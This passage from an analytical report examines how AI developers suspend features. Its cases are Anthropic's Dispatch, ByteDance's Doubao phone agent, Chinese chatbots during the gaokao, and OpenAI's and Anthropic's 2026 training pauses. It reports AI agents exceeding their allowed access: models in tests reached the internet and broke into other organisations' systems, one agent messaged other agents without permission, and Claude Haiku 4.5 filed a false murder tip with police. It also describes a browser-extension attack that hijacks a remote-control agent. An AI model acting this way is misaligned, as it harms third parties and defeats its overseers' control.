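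In May Anthropic also had less to offer customers instead. The new projects did not enter beta until 17 September, 126 days after the report. A suspension would have left a gap of several months in a product that Anthropic was promoting, and given customers a reason to try a competitor's agent. O'Brien and colleagues predict this hesitation to suspend a system once people have come to depend on it.

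On the other hand, Dispatch was a new feature for individual subscribers. Anthropic launched it as a research preview and still called it a beta in the autumn, so users had some warning that it might change. OpenAI suspended browsing under similar conditions, over a fault that did not endanger its subscribers. The flaw in Dispatch could have given an attacker control of a subscriber's computer, which was a much stronger reason to accept some disruption.

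Anthropic may also have had a middle option, closer to GitHub's, which was to stop Dispatch from taking instructions or approvals through the website but leave the phone app working. That would have helped only if Anthropic's servers could reliably tell the phone from a browser signed in to the same account, for instance by checking a secret key stored on the phone when the user paired it. Weizman found that an ordinary signed-in session was enough, so this check was evidently missing. Adding it might have taken weeks, but Anthropic had almost thirty weeks to do so.

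GitHub switched off images, which were incidental to Copilot Chat. Dispatch was harder to fix because remote instructions were its entire purpose. Any repair had to distinguish genuine instructions from false ones, which look alike when they arrive.

### The same design in other features

Weizman argues that retiring Dispatch doesn't fix the underlying mistake, which is treating access to a signed-in website account as proof that the account's owner wants a command to run on a particular computer. According to Weizman, Claude Code's Remote Control and Cowork sessions rest on the same assumption, and an extension can carry out the same attack through them.

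If that is right, Anthropic's advice that programmers switch to Remote Control moves them from one vulnerable feature to another. Cowork in the cloud should be safer for the user's computer because the agent works on Anthropic's servers. An attacker who controlled the session might still misuse any email or file storage the user had connected to it.

There is less evidence that the attack works on these other features. Weizman describes the attack on Dispatch in detail but only states that it works elsewhere, and promises a further article. The claim also suits a company that sells general protection for browsers and agents, because a flaw confined to Dispatch would stop mattering once Dispatch closed. Still, Weizman's reasoning applies to any product in which a website can direct an agent on a computer and approve what the agent does.

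Anthropic does not appear to have answered this argument in public. It could reply that people choose these features to control their computers remotely, and that no website can fully protect someone who has installed a malicious extension. That would be a reasonable defence when the extension and the agent are on the same computer, but it is weaker when they are on different ones, because an employer can check every extension on an employee's work laptop and still not know which extensions are on their home computer.

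## The Doubao phone assistant, restricted within a week of launch

The problem with Dispatch was that someone other than the user could direct the agent, whereas the problem with ByteDance's phone assistant was that it followed its owner's instructions inside other companies' apps. WeChat began logging the phone's owners out the day after its launch on 1 December 2025. ByteDance left most functions of the agent unchanged, but announced on 5 December that it would stop the assistant from operating banking and payment apps, collecting rewards meant for people, and playing some competitive games.

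### Tapping through other companies' apps

The Doubao Phone Assistant, named after ByteDance's language model, came with the Nubia M153, a prototype phone from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495), and only developers and people in the industry could buy it, according to Lv, Li and Zheng's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Resellers soon asked for almost twice that price, according to Wallstreetcn's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* (2025).

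An owner could ask the phone to find a product's lowest price, and the assistant would open and search several shopping apps. Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) lists Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo among the shopping apps it could operate, along with the restaurant guide Dianping and the travel site Trip.com. The assistant took a screenshot, the model identified where to tap, and software on the phone made the tap, repeating these steps until the task was finished. The companies therefore did not have to build a connection to the assistant first, as the makers of ChatGPT plugins did.

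Android normally prevents one app from tapping inside another. Software with the INJECT_EVENTS permission can bypass this restriction and send taps, swipes and typing to any app as if they came from the user. Phone makers usually keep the permission for their own system components, but ZTE granted it to ByteDance's assistant. The assistant could therefore work in the background, whereas tools that rely on accessibility settings need the app to be on screen, according to 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026).

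ByteDance needed a phone maker's cooperation to get this access, and Caixin reports that most of the phone makers it approached declined. Some people accused ByteDance of hacking. Its Doubao team replied that owners had to authorise the assistant before it could operate the phone, and that owners handled payments and identity checks themselves.

### From launch to restriction in four days

On the Monday of the launch, a Chinese standards body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published security guidelines for agents. Under the guidelines, an agent must not imitate a user to get past another app's verification.

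On Tuesday evening, owners began reporting that WeChat logged them out when the assistant tried to use it. Some said they could not log back in. The error message referred to an abnormal login environment. Tencent's WeChat is China's main messaging app and also handles payments, bookings and shopping. On Wednesday 智通財經 (2025), a financial news service, cited sources who said that WeChat had taken no special action against the phone.

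By Thursday, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank were telling customers in their apps to turn off the assistant before continuing. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, was also rejecting the assistant.

ByteDance first removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Caixin places this after the logouts and before the wider restrictions, so it happened between Tuesday evening and Friday.

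ByteDance announced the wider restrictions in a statement on Friday 5 December, though some reports date it to Saturday 6 December. PANews' *Doubao Mobile issued a statement regarding adjustments to its AI-powered phone operation* (2025) summarised the statement in an item stamped 10:30 on the Friday, and TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025) and China Daily also give that date. The announcement came about two and a half days after the first complaints about WeChat. OpenAI took at least seven days to act on ChatGPT browsing, but ByteDance's problem was easier to notice because owners of a much-discussed new phone were losing access to the country's main messaging app.

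Apps continued to block the phone after the statement. On 6 December, Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) listed more Alibaba apps that were reportedly blocking logins from the phone, including the second-hand marketplace Idle Fish and the ticket seller Damai.

### Removing classes of app

ByteDance announced a partial restriction of the assistant. The company described the restriction on using banking and payment apps as temporary, so that part was also a suspension.

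Banking apps and games are fairly easy to exclude, because the assistant's software has to identify the open app and can check it against a list. Collecting rewards is harder to block, because many apps give points or vouchers to people who open them every day, often a few taps from the pages where they sell things. To block this without barring the assistant from the whole app, ByteDance has to recognise the task from the owner's request or from what is on the screen. It has not explained how it does this or how often it gets it wrong.

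The assistant could still compare prices, order food and book tickets in any app that accepted it, and owners could still use their banking apps by hand. The blocks by WeChat and Alibaba were much cruder because they shut out the owner as well as the assistant. China Daily reports that some apps froze owners' accounts.

ByteDance has not said what happened to tasks in progress when the restrictions took effect. The harm was probably small, since the assistant already stopped to let the owner make any payment. A task that ended early would have left a full shopping basket or an unfinished form.

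### How the change reached phones already sold

TMTPost reports that the changes were to roll out "over the coming period". ByteDance did not say how it would make them. The INJECT_EVENTS permission covers every app, so ZTE could not have withdrawn it for banking apps alone. The restriction must have been in the assistant's own software or on ByteDance's servers.

ZTE developed the phone's underlying operating system and ByteDance developed the layer that users interact with, according to Qi Yingnan of the research firm Counterpoint, quoted in the Chinese newspaper article *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025). Owners signed in to the phone with a Doubao account instead of a ZTE one.

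The assistant also relied on remote computers. Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), a technology vendor's commentary on the phone's white paper, describes a system that splits computing between the phone and the cloud. The Doubao team promised not to store screen content in the cloud for training, which suggests that some screen content left the phone. If the model needed ByteDance's servers to choose each tap, ByteDance could have blocked the assistant in banking apps from those servers, without owners having to install anything.

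ByteDance could also have sent phones a list of barred apps or a new version of the assistant. It removed WeChat control within three days, which fits a server change or a new list slightly better than a new version, although a company can push an urgent update that quickly too.

Evidence from the following autumn shows that ByteDance can now do this remotely. In September 2026 it began sending a new version of the assistant to existing M153 owners, according to 智东西's *豆包手机助手正式版突然官宣，跨App办事能力暴涨，努比亚新机首发* (2026). Since October it has also kept a list of apps that the assistant must not use, for both the M153 and a newer phone. It may have built that list only after the trouble in December 2025.

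### Pressure, money and regulators

Pressure from other companies best explains the timing. By the time ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to control WeChat and banking apps, WeChat and at least two large banks were already blocking the assistant. ByteDance lost little by removing features that no longer worked, and each further attempt to use them could have locked a phone's owner out of an account.

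Pressure explains the choice of apps less well. Taobao was also refusing the assistant, but ByteDance did not list shopping among the restricted classes, though PANews notes that the list was not exhaustive. ByteDance said it was worried about users' money, which would account for the difference. Banks had grounds for concern, because they could not tell the agent's taps from a customer's. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) also describes a widely shared video in which an owner's bank balance appeared on other devices signed in to the same Doubao account. That would be a fault in how the assistant handled what it read, and requiring owners to make payments themselves would not have prevented it.

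The other two restrictions did little to protect owners' money. Apps offer rewards to attract people's attention, so they lose out when a machine collects the rewards, and automated play is unfair to other players. ByteDance seems to have made these concessions to app companies and their users. It also asked the industry to avoid "one-size-fits-all" limits that would stop people from using AI.

Tencent said that it had taken no specific action and that the phone might have triggered existing security controls. This is plausible. Wallstreetcn points out that WeChat's terms forbid automated operation through unauthorised software, and that simulated taps look much like the programs spammers use to create accounts and post advertisements. A system built to catch those programs could have logged out M153 owners before anyone at Tencent knew about the phone. Wallstreetcn also cites a Goldman Sachs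 report which found that the assistant on Xiaomi's phones couldn't operate WeChat either, so ByteDance was not the only company affected.

Tencent has also acted deliberately against rivals before. According to Caixin, Tencent reported Huawei to regulators in 2017 over a phone that made suggestions based on people's WeChat conversations, and in 2020 it blocked links from ByteDance's office app Feishu. Even if the first logouts were automatic, Tencent could have made an exception for the phone once it knew the cause. Tencent would therefore be responsible for keeping the block in place even if its statement is accurate about 2 December.

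The evidence of a commercial motive is somewhat stronger for Alibaba. According to the same Goldman Sachs report, Xiaomi's assistant could operate Taobao. But that assistant may have used a different method or had Alibaba's consent, so the comparison doesn't prove that the motive was commercial.

There is little evidence that regulators forced the change. Some media reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance executives over security and competition, but TechNode cited a source familiar with the matter who said this was untrue. Sacks visited Beijing just after the launch and heard from people in the industry that regulators were watching how the phone fared before deciding whether to intervene, which is consistent with the denial. ByteDance may still have wanted to act before anyone ordered it to.

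The dispute was about whose permission an agent needs. ByteDance relied on the phone owner's permission. Liu Xiaochun, a law professor quoted by China Daily, agreed, arguing that an agent lawfully expresses a user's wishes if it has the user's explicit authorisation and follows the rules on personal data. The app companies wanted agents to need their permission too. Amazon had taken a similar position in the United States a month earlier, when it sued Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site.

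### The 2026 version and its rules for apps

ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, 283 days after the statement. The Nubia NaviX Ultra, a new phone that included the assistant, went on sale two days later. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reports that the assistant's ability to operate the phone was now a beta feature.

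The Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which came with it, lets an app's developer declare what the assistant may do in the app. Developers can block the assistant from the whole app or only from certain pages. They can also forbid particular actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content (罗, 2026, *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*). According to 极客公园, ByteDance had previously decided alone which apps the assistant would operate, and developers had no formal way to object.

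For the first 30 days, the assistant did not operate other companies' apps unless their developers had agreed. This restriction was far broader than the one in December 2025. A reporter who tested the new phone on 16 September could not get it to post, shop or order food through WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao, though it could use ByteDance's own products, according to 每日经济新闻's *豆包手机二代”落地* (2026).

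On 14 October, ByteDance began treating a developer's silence as permission for the assistant to use its app, rather than as refusal. It is giving the assistant access to apps in stages, according to how risky it judges them to be.

| Period | Apps the assistant may operate |
|---|---|
| At launch, 1 December 2025 | Any app that does not block it |
| After the statement of 5 December 2025 | As before, without WeChat, banking and payment apps, some games and reward collection |
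| 14 September to 14 October 2026 | ByteDance's own apps and those whose developers have agreed |
| From 14 October 2026 | Apps whose developers have not refused, in stages by risk |

ByteDance's list of apps that refused the Doubao phone grew from 151 to 155 during 14 October. 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) counts 66 from Tencent, 23 from Alibaba, 14 from the video company Kuaishou and 11 from Meituan, including their affiliates' apps. Several banks and all three national telecom operators are also on the list. Tencent's refusals under SAEP are deliberate, whatever happened inside the company in December 2025.

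The assistant cannot operate in the apps of banks that have refused it, even if ByteDance lifts its own suspension. Whether it can operate in the apps of banks that have not replied depends on ByteDance's risk levels. ByteDance does not appear to have announced an end to the suspension.

The makers of the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) attributes this to competition, since both companies have their own users and would gain little from letting another company's assistant work through their apps. The list doesn't give reasons, so a refusal alone is not evidence that the developer considers the assistant dangerous.

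An app developer can still refuse at any time. ByteDance promises to respond within three working days and updates the list every Wednesday, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). Three working days is reasonable for paperwork but slow in an emergency, though ByteDance may be able to act much faster when it chooses to. Like robots.txt, SAEP works only because the company running the agent obeys it, and it does not bind the makers of other assistants.

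It also did not stop the conflict with Tencent. On the evening of 24 September, NaviX Ultra owners began reporting that Tencent's game Honor of Kings was showing a warning about their device and removing them from the game. ByteDance said the assistant had not interacted with the game at all, apologised, and advised owners to stop trying to log in, according to 每日经济新闻's *豆包手机助手致歉* (2026). A source cited in 信報財經新聞's *豆包AI手機玩王者榮耀現異常* said the game's security rules had not been changed to target the phone. Yicai reported in mid-October that the cause was still unconfirmed.

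Both accounts could be true. A game's security software may flag a phone because a program on it has permission to simulate taps, even if the program never uses that permission. ByteDance can stop its assistant from playing the game, but the assistant still has the permission, and Tencent has only ByteDance's assurance that it won't play.

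## Chinese chatbots during the national university entrance exam

In June 2025, and again a year later, ByteDance's and Tencent's chatbots refused to answer photographed exam questions on the same days during the national university entrance exam. Users got a polite refusal or an error message. Alibaba, Moonshot (which makes the chatbot Kimi) and DeepSeek imposed similar limits. This is the clearest case of competing AI developers switching off the same feature at the same time.

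Chinese chatbot companies restricted their products during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, which ran from 7 to 10 June in 2025 and had 13.35 million applicants (Mothership, *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating*, 2025). The result is often the only thing a school leaver can show a university (Ding, *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*, 2025). Candidates may not use phones in the exam hall, but one who smuggled in a phone or camera glasses could photograph a question and have a chatbot solve it. Nobody had publicly reported such a case at the gaokao when Zhang described the restrictions in *China's Gaokao Puts Domestic AI Models to the Test* (2025), so they were a precaution.

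Photo recognition is a tool feature rather than an agentic one, because the model only generates text about a picture the user supplies and changes nothing outside the conversation. The case therefore provides no evidence about stopping an agent halfway through a task, but it is relevant to whether rivals will give up a feature together, since any chatbot that kept solving photographed questions could have won users from the others.

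### Two ways to refuse an exam question

The companies used two methods in 2025. Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition altogether during exam hours. Alibaba and ByteDance kept it running but refused pictures that looked like exam papers. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) summarises tests that the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily ran on several apps that June. Together with Ding's report, they give this picture:

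| App | Ordinary photo | Photo of an exam question |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi (Moonshot) | Refused | Refused |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Refused | Refused |
| Tongyi (Alibaba, running Qwen) | Recognised | Refused |
| Quark (Alibaba) | Recognised | Refused |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Recognised | Refused |

The extent of DeepSeek's restrictions is less clear. Zhang reports that it imposed the strictest limits, and a user quoted by Mothership could not upload pictures to it, which suggests a full suspension.

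A full suspension is easy to implement. The developer adds start and end times to a feature flag, and the server checks the time before it passes a picture to the model. The block doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so a cheat can't get round it by cropping or tilting the photo. But everyone else loses the feature too, including people who want to translate a menu or identify a plant.

University students were the most vocal about this because many had their own final exams that week. According to Zhang, one popular complaint on Chinese social media was that "College students are the real victims of the Gaokao". The DeepSeek user wrote that they had to download ChatGPT again.

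To refuse only exam questions, the software has to accept each picture and judge whether it shows one. The real papers are secret until the exam starts, so a developer can't prepare a list of questions to match against. The filter has to rely on general features such as question numbers, answer options and formulas, which also appear in practice papers and university problem sheets. A student revising for a physics final might therefore still be refused help. The filter can also miss a real exam question, for example if a candidate copies it out by hand.

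Suppose an app receives a million photos during one exam paper. Of these, 200,000 show study questions, and ten of those come from candidates who are cheating. A full suspension refuses all million. A filter that catches 95 percent of study questions and wrongly refuses 1 percent of other pictures refuses 190,000 study questions and 8,000 other pictures, nearly all from people who are not cheating. It allows about 800,000 pictures that the suspension would refuse. But if its errors are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten cheats gets an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the chance is higher if they can try again with a different photo.

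Users can still type out a question when photos are blocked. Some companies also blocked text that mentioned the gaokao or particular exam subjects, according to Zhang, although DeepSeek still gave fairly good answers when the wording was more general. Keywords are a poor guide to cheating because someone can type a maths problem without naming the exam, and a parent asking what time the gaokao finishes will probably name it.

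The companies could apply either method on their own servers, but neither reaches the models that Alibaba and DeepSeek publish for download.

### The repeat in June 2026

In May 2026 a rumour spread on Chinese social media that AI tools would be unavailable during the exam. The news outlet Red Star News asked several companies about it on 26 May. Doubao's customer service said the app would work normally, but that answering photographed questions and similar functions would be switched off. It added that it had not yet received a notice. A Tencent employee said Yuanbao had declined to answer exam questions the year before. Baidu, which makes the Wenxin models, said it had not received notice of any restriction. An employee of iFlytek, a maker of speech and education software, had no definite information but expected limits on every large model. China Youth Daily's *“高考期间AI工具将禁用”？豆包、元宝等回应*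 (2026) reports these replies.

Three days later, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026), the state broadcaster CCTV reported that it had contacted the main AI platforms and all of them planned controls. The companies would block photo recognition and explanations only during exam sessions, and would still answer everyday questions. Online homework tools for schoolchildren would also stop answering. In 2025 none of the companies had made an official statement, and the public learned of the restrictions mainly from students who ran into them.

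The exam began on 7 June, with 12.9 million people registered, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Southern Metropolis Daily's *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？记者在考点实测！* (2026) describes how reporters outside an exam centre in Shenzhen sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock paper at 8:30 that morning, before the first paper started, and Doubao refused it. Once the exam was under way, they tried the same picture on Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek, which also refused it. The mock paper contained no live exam questions, so the refusals show that the restriction extended beyond the exam's own questions.

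Doubao gave the reporters two explanations. On an iPhone, it said the feature was closed for fairness and would reopen after each exam session. On a Huawei phone, it said the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. ByteDance may run one check when an image arrives and another before the model answers, or the two phones may have had different versions of the app. A user who saw only the second message could easily have mistaken it for a technical fault and kept trying.

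Companies may have moved towards the narrower method in the second year. *大厂AI，激战高考* (Wang, 2026) reports that people could still use AI tools to identify scenery and food during the exam, and that text conversations were unaffected, but it does not list the apps one by one. *高考AI“限时静音”背后* (中国网, 2026), a commentary on a state news portal, includes essay writing among the functions that Doubao, Yuanbao and others had closed. Essay requests are normally text, so either the restrictions varied from app to app or one of the two accounts is too simple.

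If Doubao's message was accurate, ByteDance switched the feature off and on again for every exam paper over several days. None of the other cases involves such frequent switching. This case is good evidence that a developer can switch a feature off and on routinely, but not that it can do so quickly, because ByteDance knew the exam timetable months in advance.

### No published order

Neither China's education ministry nor its internet regulator appears to have published an instruction for chatbot developers to restrict their products during the exam. The press reports do not name an industry body that arranged the restrictions either. The authorities' published statements are more general.

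In May 2025, shortly before that year's exam, the Chinese Ministry of Education issued its *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), which covers plagiarism and cheating but gives its advice to schools. On 30 May, the ministry, the internet regulator and the police announced a crackdown on offences connected with the gaokao. According to Zhang, it targeted fake study materials and products marketed as using AI to predict the exam questions.

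In 2026 some commentators did point to a government requirement. 闪电新闻's *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”* (2026), a commentary from Shandong's state broadcaster, cited a document in which five government departments explicitly called for measures against AI-assisted exam cheating. This is apparently the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which the Chinese Ministry of Education and four other departments issued in April. Its security section calls for monitoring and emergency mechanisms to prevent fraud, academic misconduct, leaks of private information and exam-oriented "rat races", but does not mention exam cheating by name or order anyone to switch off chatbot features. The plan also came out ten months after the first round of restrictions, so it cannot have caused that round.

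The exam security campaign of June 2026 is no more specific, and neither of two statements about it lists chatbots. *“2026年高考护航行动”启动实施* (郑, 2026) lists targets including cheating by phone, sales of cheating equipment, people who sit the exam for someone else, and harmful material online. The ministry's longer statement, *教育部会同有关部门全力以赴保障2026年高考安全* (2026), adds better security gates to detect phones and smart glasses.

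### Instruction, expectation or independent choice

Officials could still have given an instruction privately. The best evidence is that Doubao's customer service said no notice had arrived "yet", which implies that the company expected one. Baidu gave a similar reply. By 6 June, 闪电新闻 was listing Baidu's chatbot among those with restrictions, so Baidu may have received a notice in between.

But the remark is weaker evidence than the English translation suggests. City News Service translates the replies as referring to "official notices" and "directives", whereas the Chinese text has only *tongzhi*, an ordinary word for a notice. A customer service employee might use it for a memo from the company's own managers. Doubao's staff also knew already which function would be off, so any government notice that followed would have confirmed a decision ByteDance had made at least provisionally.

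The wording of the refusals is ambiguous too. In 2025 Yuanbao and Kimi said, in almost the same words, that the function was unavailable during the exam to keep it fair. Both companies might have copied an official text, one might have copied the other, or each might have written it independently, since almost any company would give that explanation. The two methods of blocking photos suggest that nobody issued detailed technical instructions, but officials could have told every company to stop answering exam questions and let each choose how.

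A shared expectation explains the evidence from 2026 better. The companies had all seen what happened in 2025, and Tencent's employee referred to that year when asked about 2026. The iFlytek employee predicted limits across the industry without having heard of any order. Wang already called the restrictions customary. When CCTV then asked each platform about its plans, a company would have found it awkward to be the only one without any, whether or not it had received a notice.

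They also had reason to fear the consequences of doing nothing. Two days before the exam, 新华网's *公安机关、教育部门提醒2026年高考考生诚信赴考* (2026) reminded candidates that organising cheating in the gaokao carries a prison sentence of up to seven years in serious cases. That law is aimed at people who run cheating schemes, and it is far from clear that it would cover a chatbot, but no company would want to be the test case. Zhang thought that any suggestion of AI helping candidates could become a political crisis, and described the companies' response as "strategic self-censorship".

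Each company might also have made the decision independently. The identical dates are not evidence against this, because the exam timetable set them. Independent choice is hard to distinguish from shared expectation, since both would produce the same refusals at the same hours. The companies' statements to reporters point to shared expectation in 2026. In 2025 there was no earlier round to imitate, yet five competitors acted within the same few days without announcing anything. A private instruction is therefore more plausible for 2025 than for 2026.

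Chinese commentators also gave differing accounts of who was behind the restrictions. 闪电新闻 described them both as a consensus among the platforms and as a collective brake that ran from government regulators down to the companies. 中国网 called them technical self-discipline. Both outlets belong to the state and were praising the result, so they had little reason to establish who had decided on it. The companies may also have made a direct agreement, which would raise questions of competition law in many countries, but no participant has described one.

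### Why the exam was an easy case

Because every company knew the exam dates well in advance, each could prepare, test and switch on its filter without talking to competitors. In an unforeseen emergency, someone first has to discover the fault and then tell the other developers, who may not believe that their own products have it.

The disabled feature, solving photographed exam questions, was also narrow, and the companies kept the chatbots available for nearly everything else. When an agent starts behaving dangerously, by contrast, its developer may not know at first which tool to withdraw, or may find that business customers depend on it.

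Each closure lasted only as long as an exam session, plus perhaps a short margin, so the companies had little time to lose customers to one another. Everyone also knew when each closure would end, whereas OpenAI had no set end date when it suspended browsing in 2023.

The companies also had a commercial reason to switch the features off. They compete to advise families on which universities to apply to once the results are out, and a cheating scandal during the exam would have hurt that business. More than ten million people used Baidu's assistant for this advice on 25 June 2025 alone, two weeks after the exam, according to media reports cited by Xinhua. Few emergencies would give every developer such a direct commercial incentive.

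Public opinion was mostly favourable. Some people asked why the restrictions were needed when exam security was already so strict, while many others thought them unavoidable for fairness (Asia Business Daily). Xie Yongjiang, a law professor quoted in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026), argued that AI could magnify even the smallest gap in the exam's organisation. People readily understand why candidates should not cheat, but they may be less patient if a developer removes an agent they use every day because of a technical flaw that it can't yet describe publicly without helping attackers.

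Of these conditions, a strong state is the most likely to hold in an emergency. The Chinese authorities could have punished a company that refused to cooperate, so they probably had less need to give an explicit order. A government can also act quickly where companies are not used to anticipating what it wants, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026, but that order named only two models from one company. To get several companies to withdraw the same kind of tool, officials would need to know which tools were dangerous and who offered them, and they might not know either in the first hours.

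State pressure also does not reach foreign developers. Zhang noted that ChatGPT and Claude could still answer gaokao questions in 2025 while the Chinese chatbots refused. This mattered little for the exam, because a candidate still had to get a phone past security and find a working connection. If the feature itself had been dangerous, users could have kept using it through a foreign developer, as the DeepSeek user planned to do for schoolwork.

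## Whether rival developers act together

No American developers are known to have switched off a public feature together, as Chinese chatbot companies did during the gaokao. When OpenAI suspended ChatGPT browsing in 2023, Microsoft left Bing Chat online. In the closest parallel, OpenAI and Anthropic both cut off internal models in testing or training from the live internet between July and October 2026, after agents from each company had broken into other organisations' systems.

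### The pauses of 2026

Reports give different dates for OpenAI's first pause because the company took two separate steps. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the pause in July, while other reports give 18 August. The July date reflects the first step. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted research runs that could execute code or reach the internet immediately after the Hugging Face incident, which it disclosed on 21 July.

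OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August but did not give its start date.

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company later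 paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Associated Press linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. But the pause began five days before that disclosure, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

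On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents. It had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its agents, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Halts research runs that can execute code or reach the internet | Stops all cybersecurity tests |
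| Disclosed in August | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Pause of several weeks in riskier reinforcement learning |
| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | |
| 9 October | | Announces that internal evaluations have lost live internet access |

### Public products stayed on

Neither company appears to have restricted browsing or agents in its public products during these pauses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the July events did not affect its products' capabilities or availability. Work on customer-facing products continued through the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A week after announcing that pause, OpenAI let paying subscribers use ChatGPT on websites that require a login. Anthropic's new testing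 rules exempted customers who used its models with safeguards, and in September the company merged Cowork with ordinary chat.

The companies had a reason to treat their products differently from the models in the July incidents, which ran with reduced safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the break-ins.

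That defence applies better to hacking than to everyday misuse of a website. One of the October disclosures involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic already sold to the public, and the harmful action was filling in a form.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In a test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. Claude submitted a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

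Anthropic did not discover the false tip for more than two months, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and no investigator had received it.

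OpenAI can halt a research job within 35 seconds of deciding to, but a switch like that would have made no difference here, because submitting a form takes moments and nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to stop. Other incidents that year also went unnoticed for a long time. SecurityWeek reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January, and that Anthropic discovered this in August, when it found a batch of test records its July review had missed.

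| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | More than two months, at most 81 days |
| Earliest of the three Claude break-ins | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days |
| Break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August at the earliest | At least 182 days |

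The eight-day figure for Hugging Face makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was. A team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the test runs until 19 July. Under the delay formula, detection ended in May, and the information then took about seven weeks to reach someone who would act on it.

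Better monitoring can shorten these delays. OpenAI tested its current monitoring system on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The test used behaviour OpenAI already knew about, so the system may do worse on something new.

### Coordination or similar problems

OpenAI's published account of what happened at Hugging Face quickly led Anthropic to start its review. But Anthropic stopped its tests only after finding signs of trouble in its own records, which would have been a good reason to stop regardless of what OpenAI did.

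The companies' public statements in August don't suggest a joint plan. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks. That pause was probably under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic contrasted itself with OpenAI. The autumn dates don't match either, since OpenAI had resumed training eight days before Anthropic announced its own internet cut-off.

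Even so, the two companies ended up with similar limits on internet access. Shared circumstances are enough to explain this. Both had agents that broke into real systems during tests, both brought in the evaluation group METR to investigate, and both faced pressure from politicians and the press.

The evidence of coordination would be stronger if there were a record of contact between the companies before either had decided to pause, or a promise by one to stop if the other did. A pause by a developer that had found no problem of its own would also suggest coordination. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have revealed a pause by early September, and both had incidents to explain it. Restart dates could also provide evidence. If Anthropic had finished its repairs but kept its tests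 switched off until OpenAI was ready, it would have been accepting a delay for the sake of a joint effort.

### Calls for a common brake

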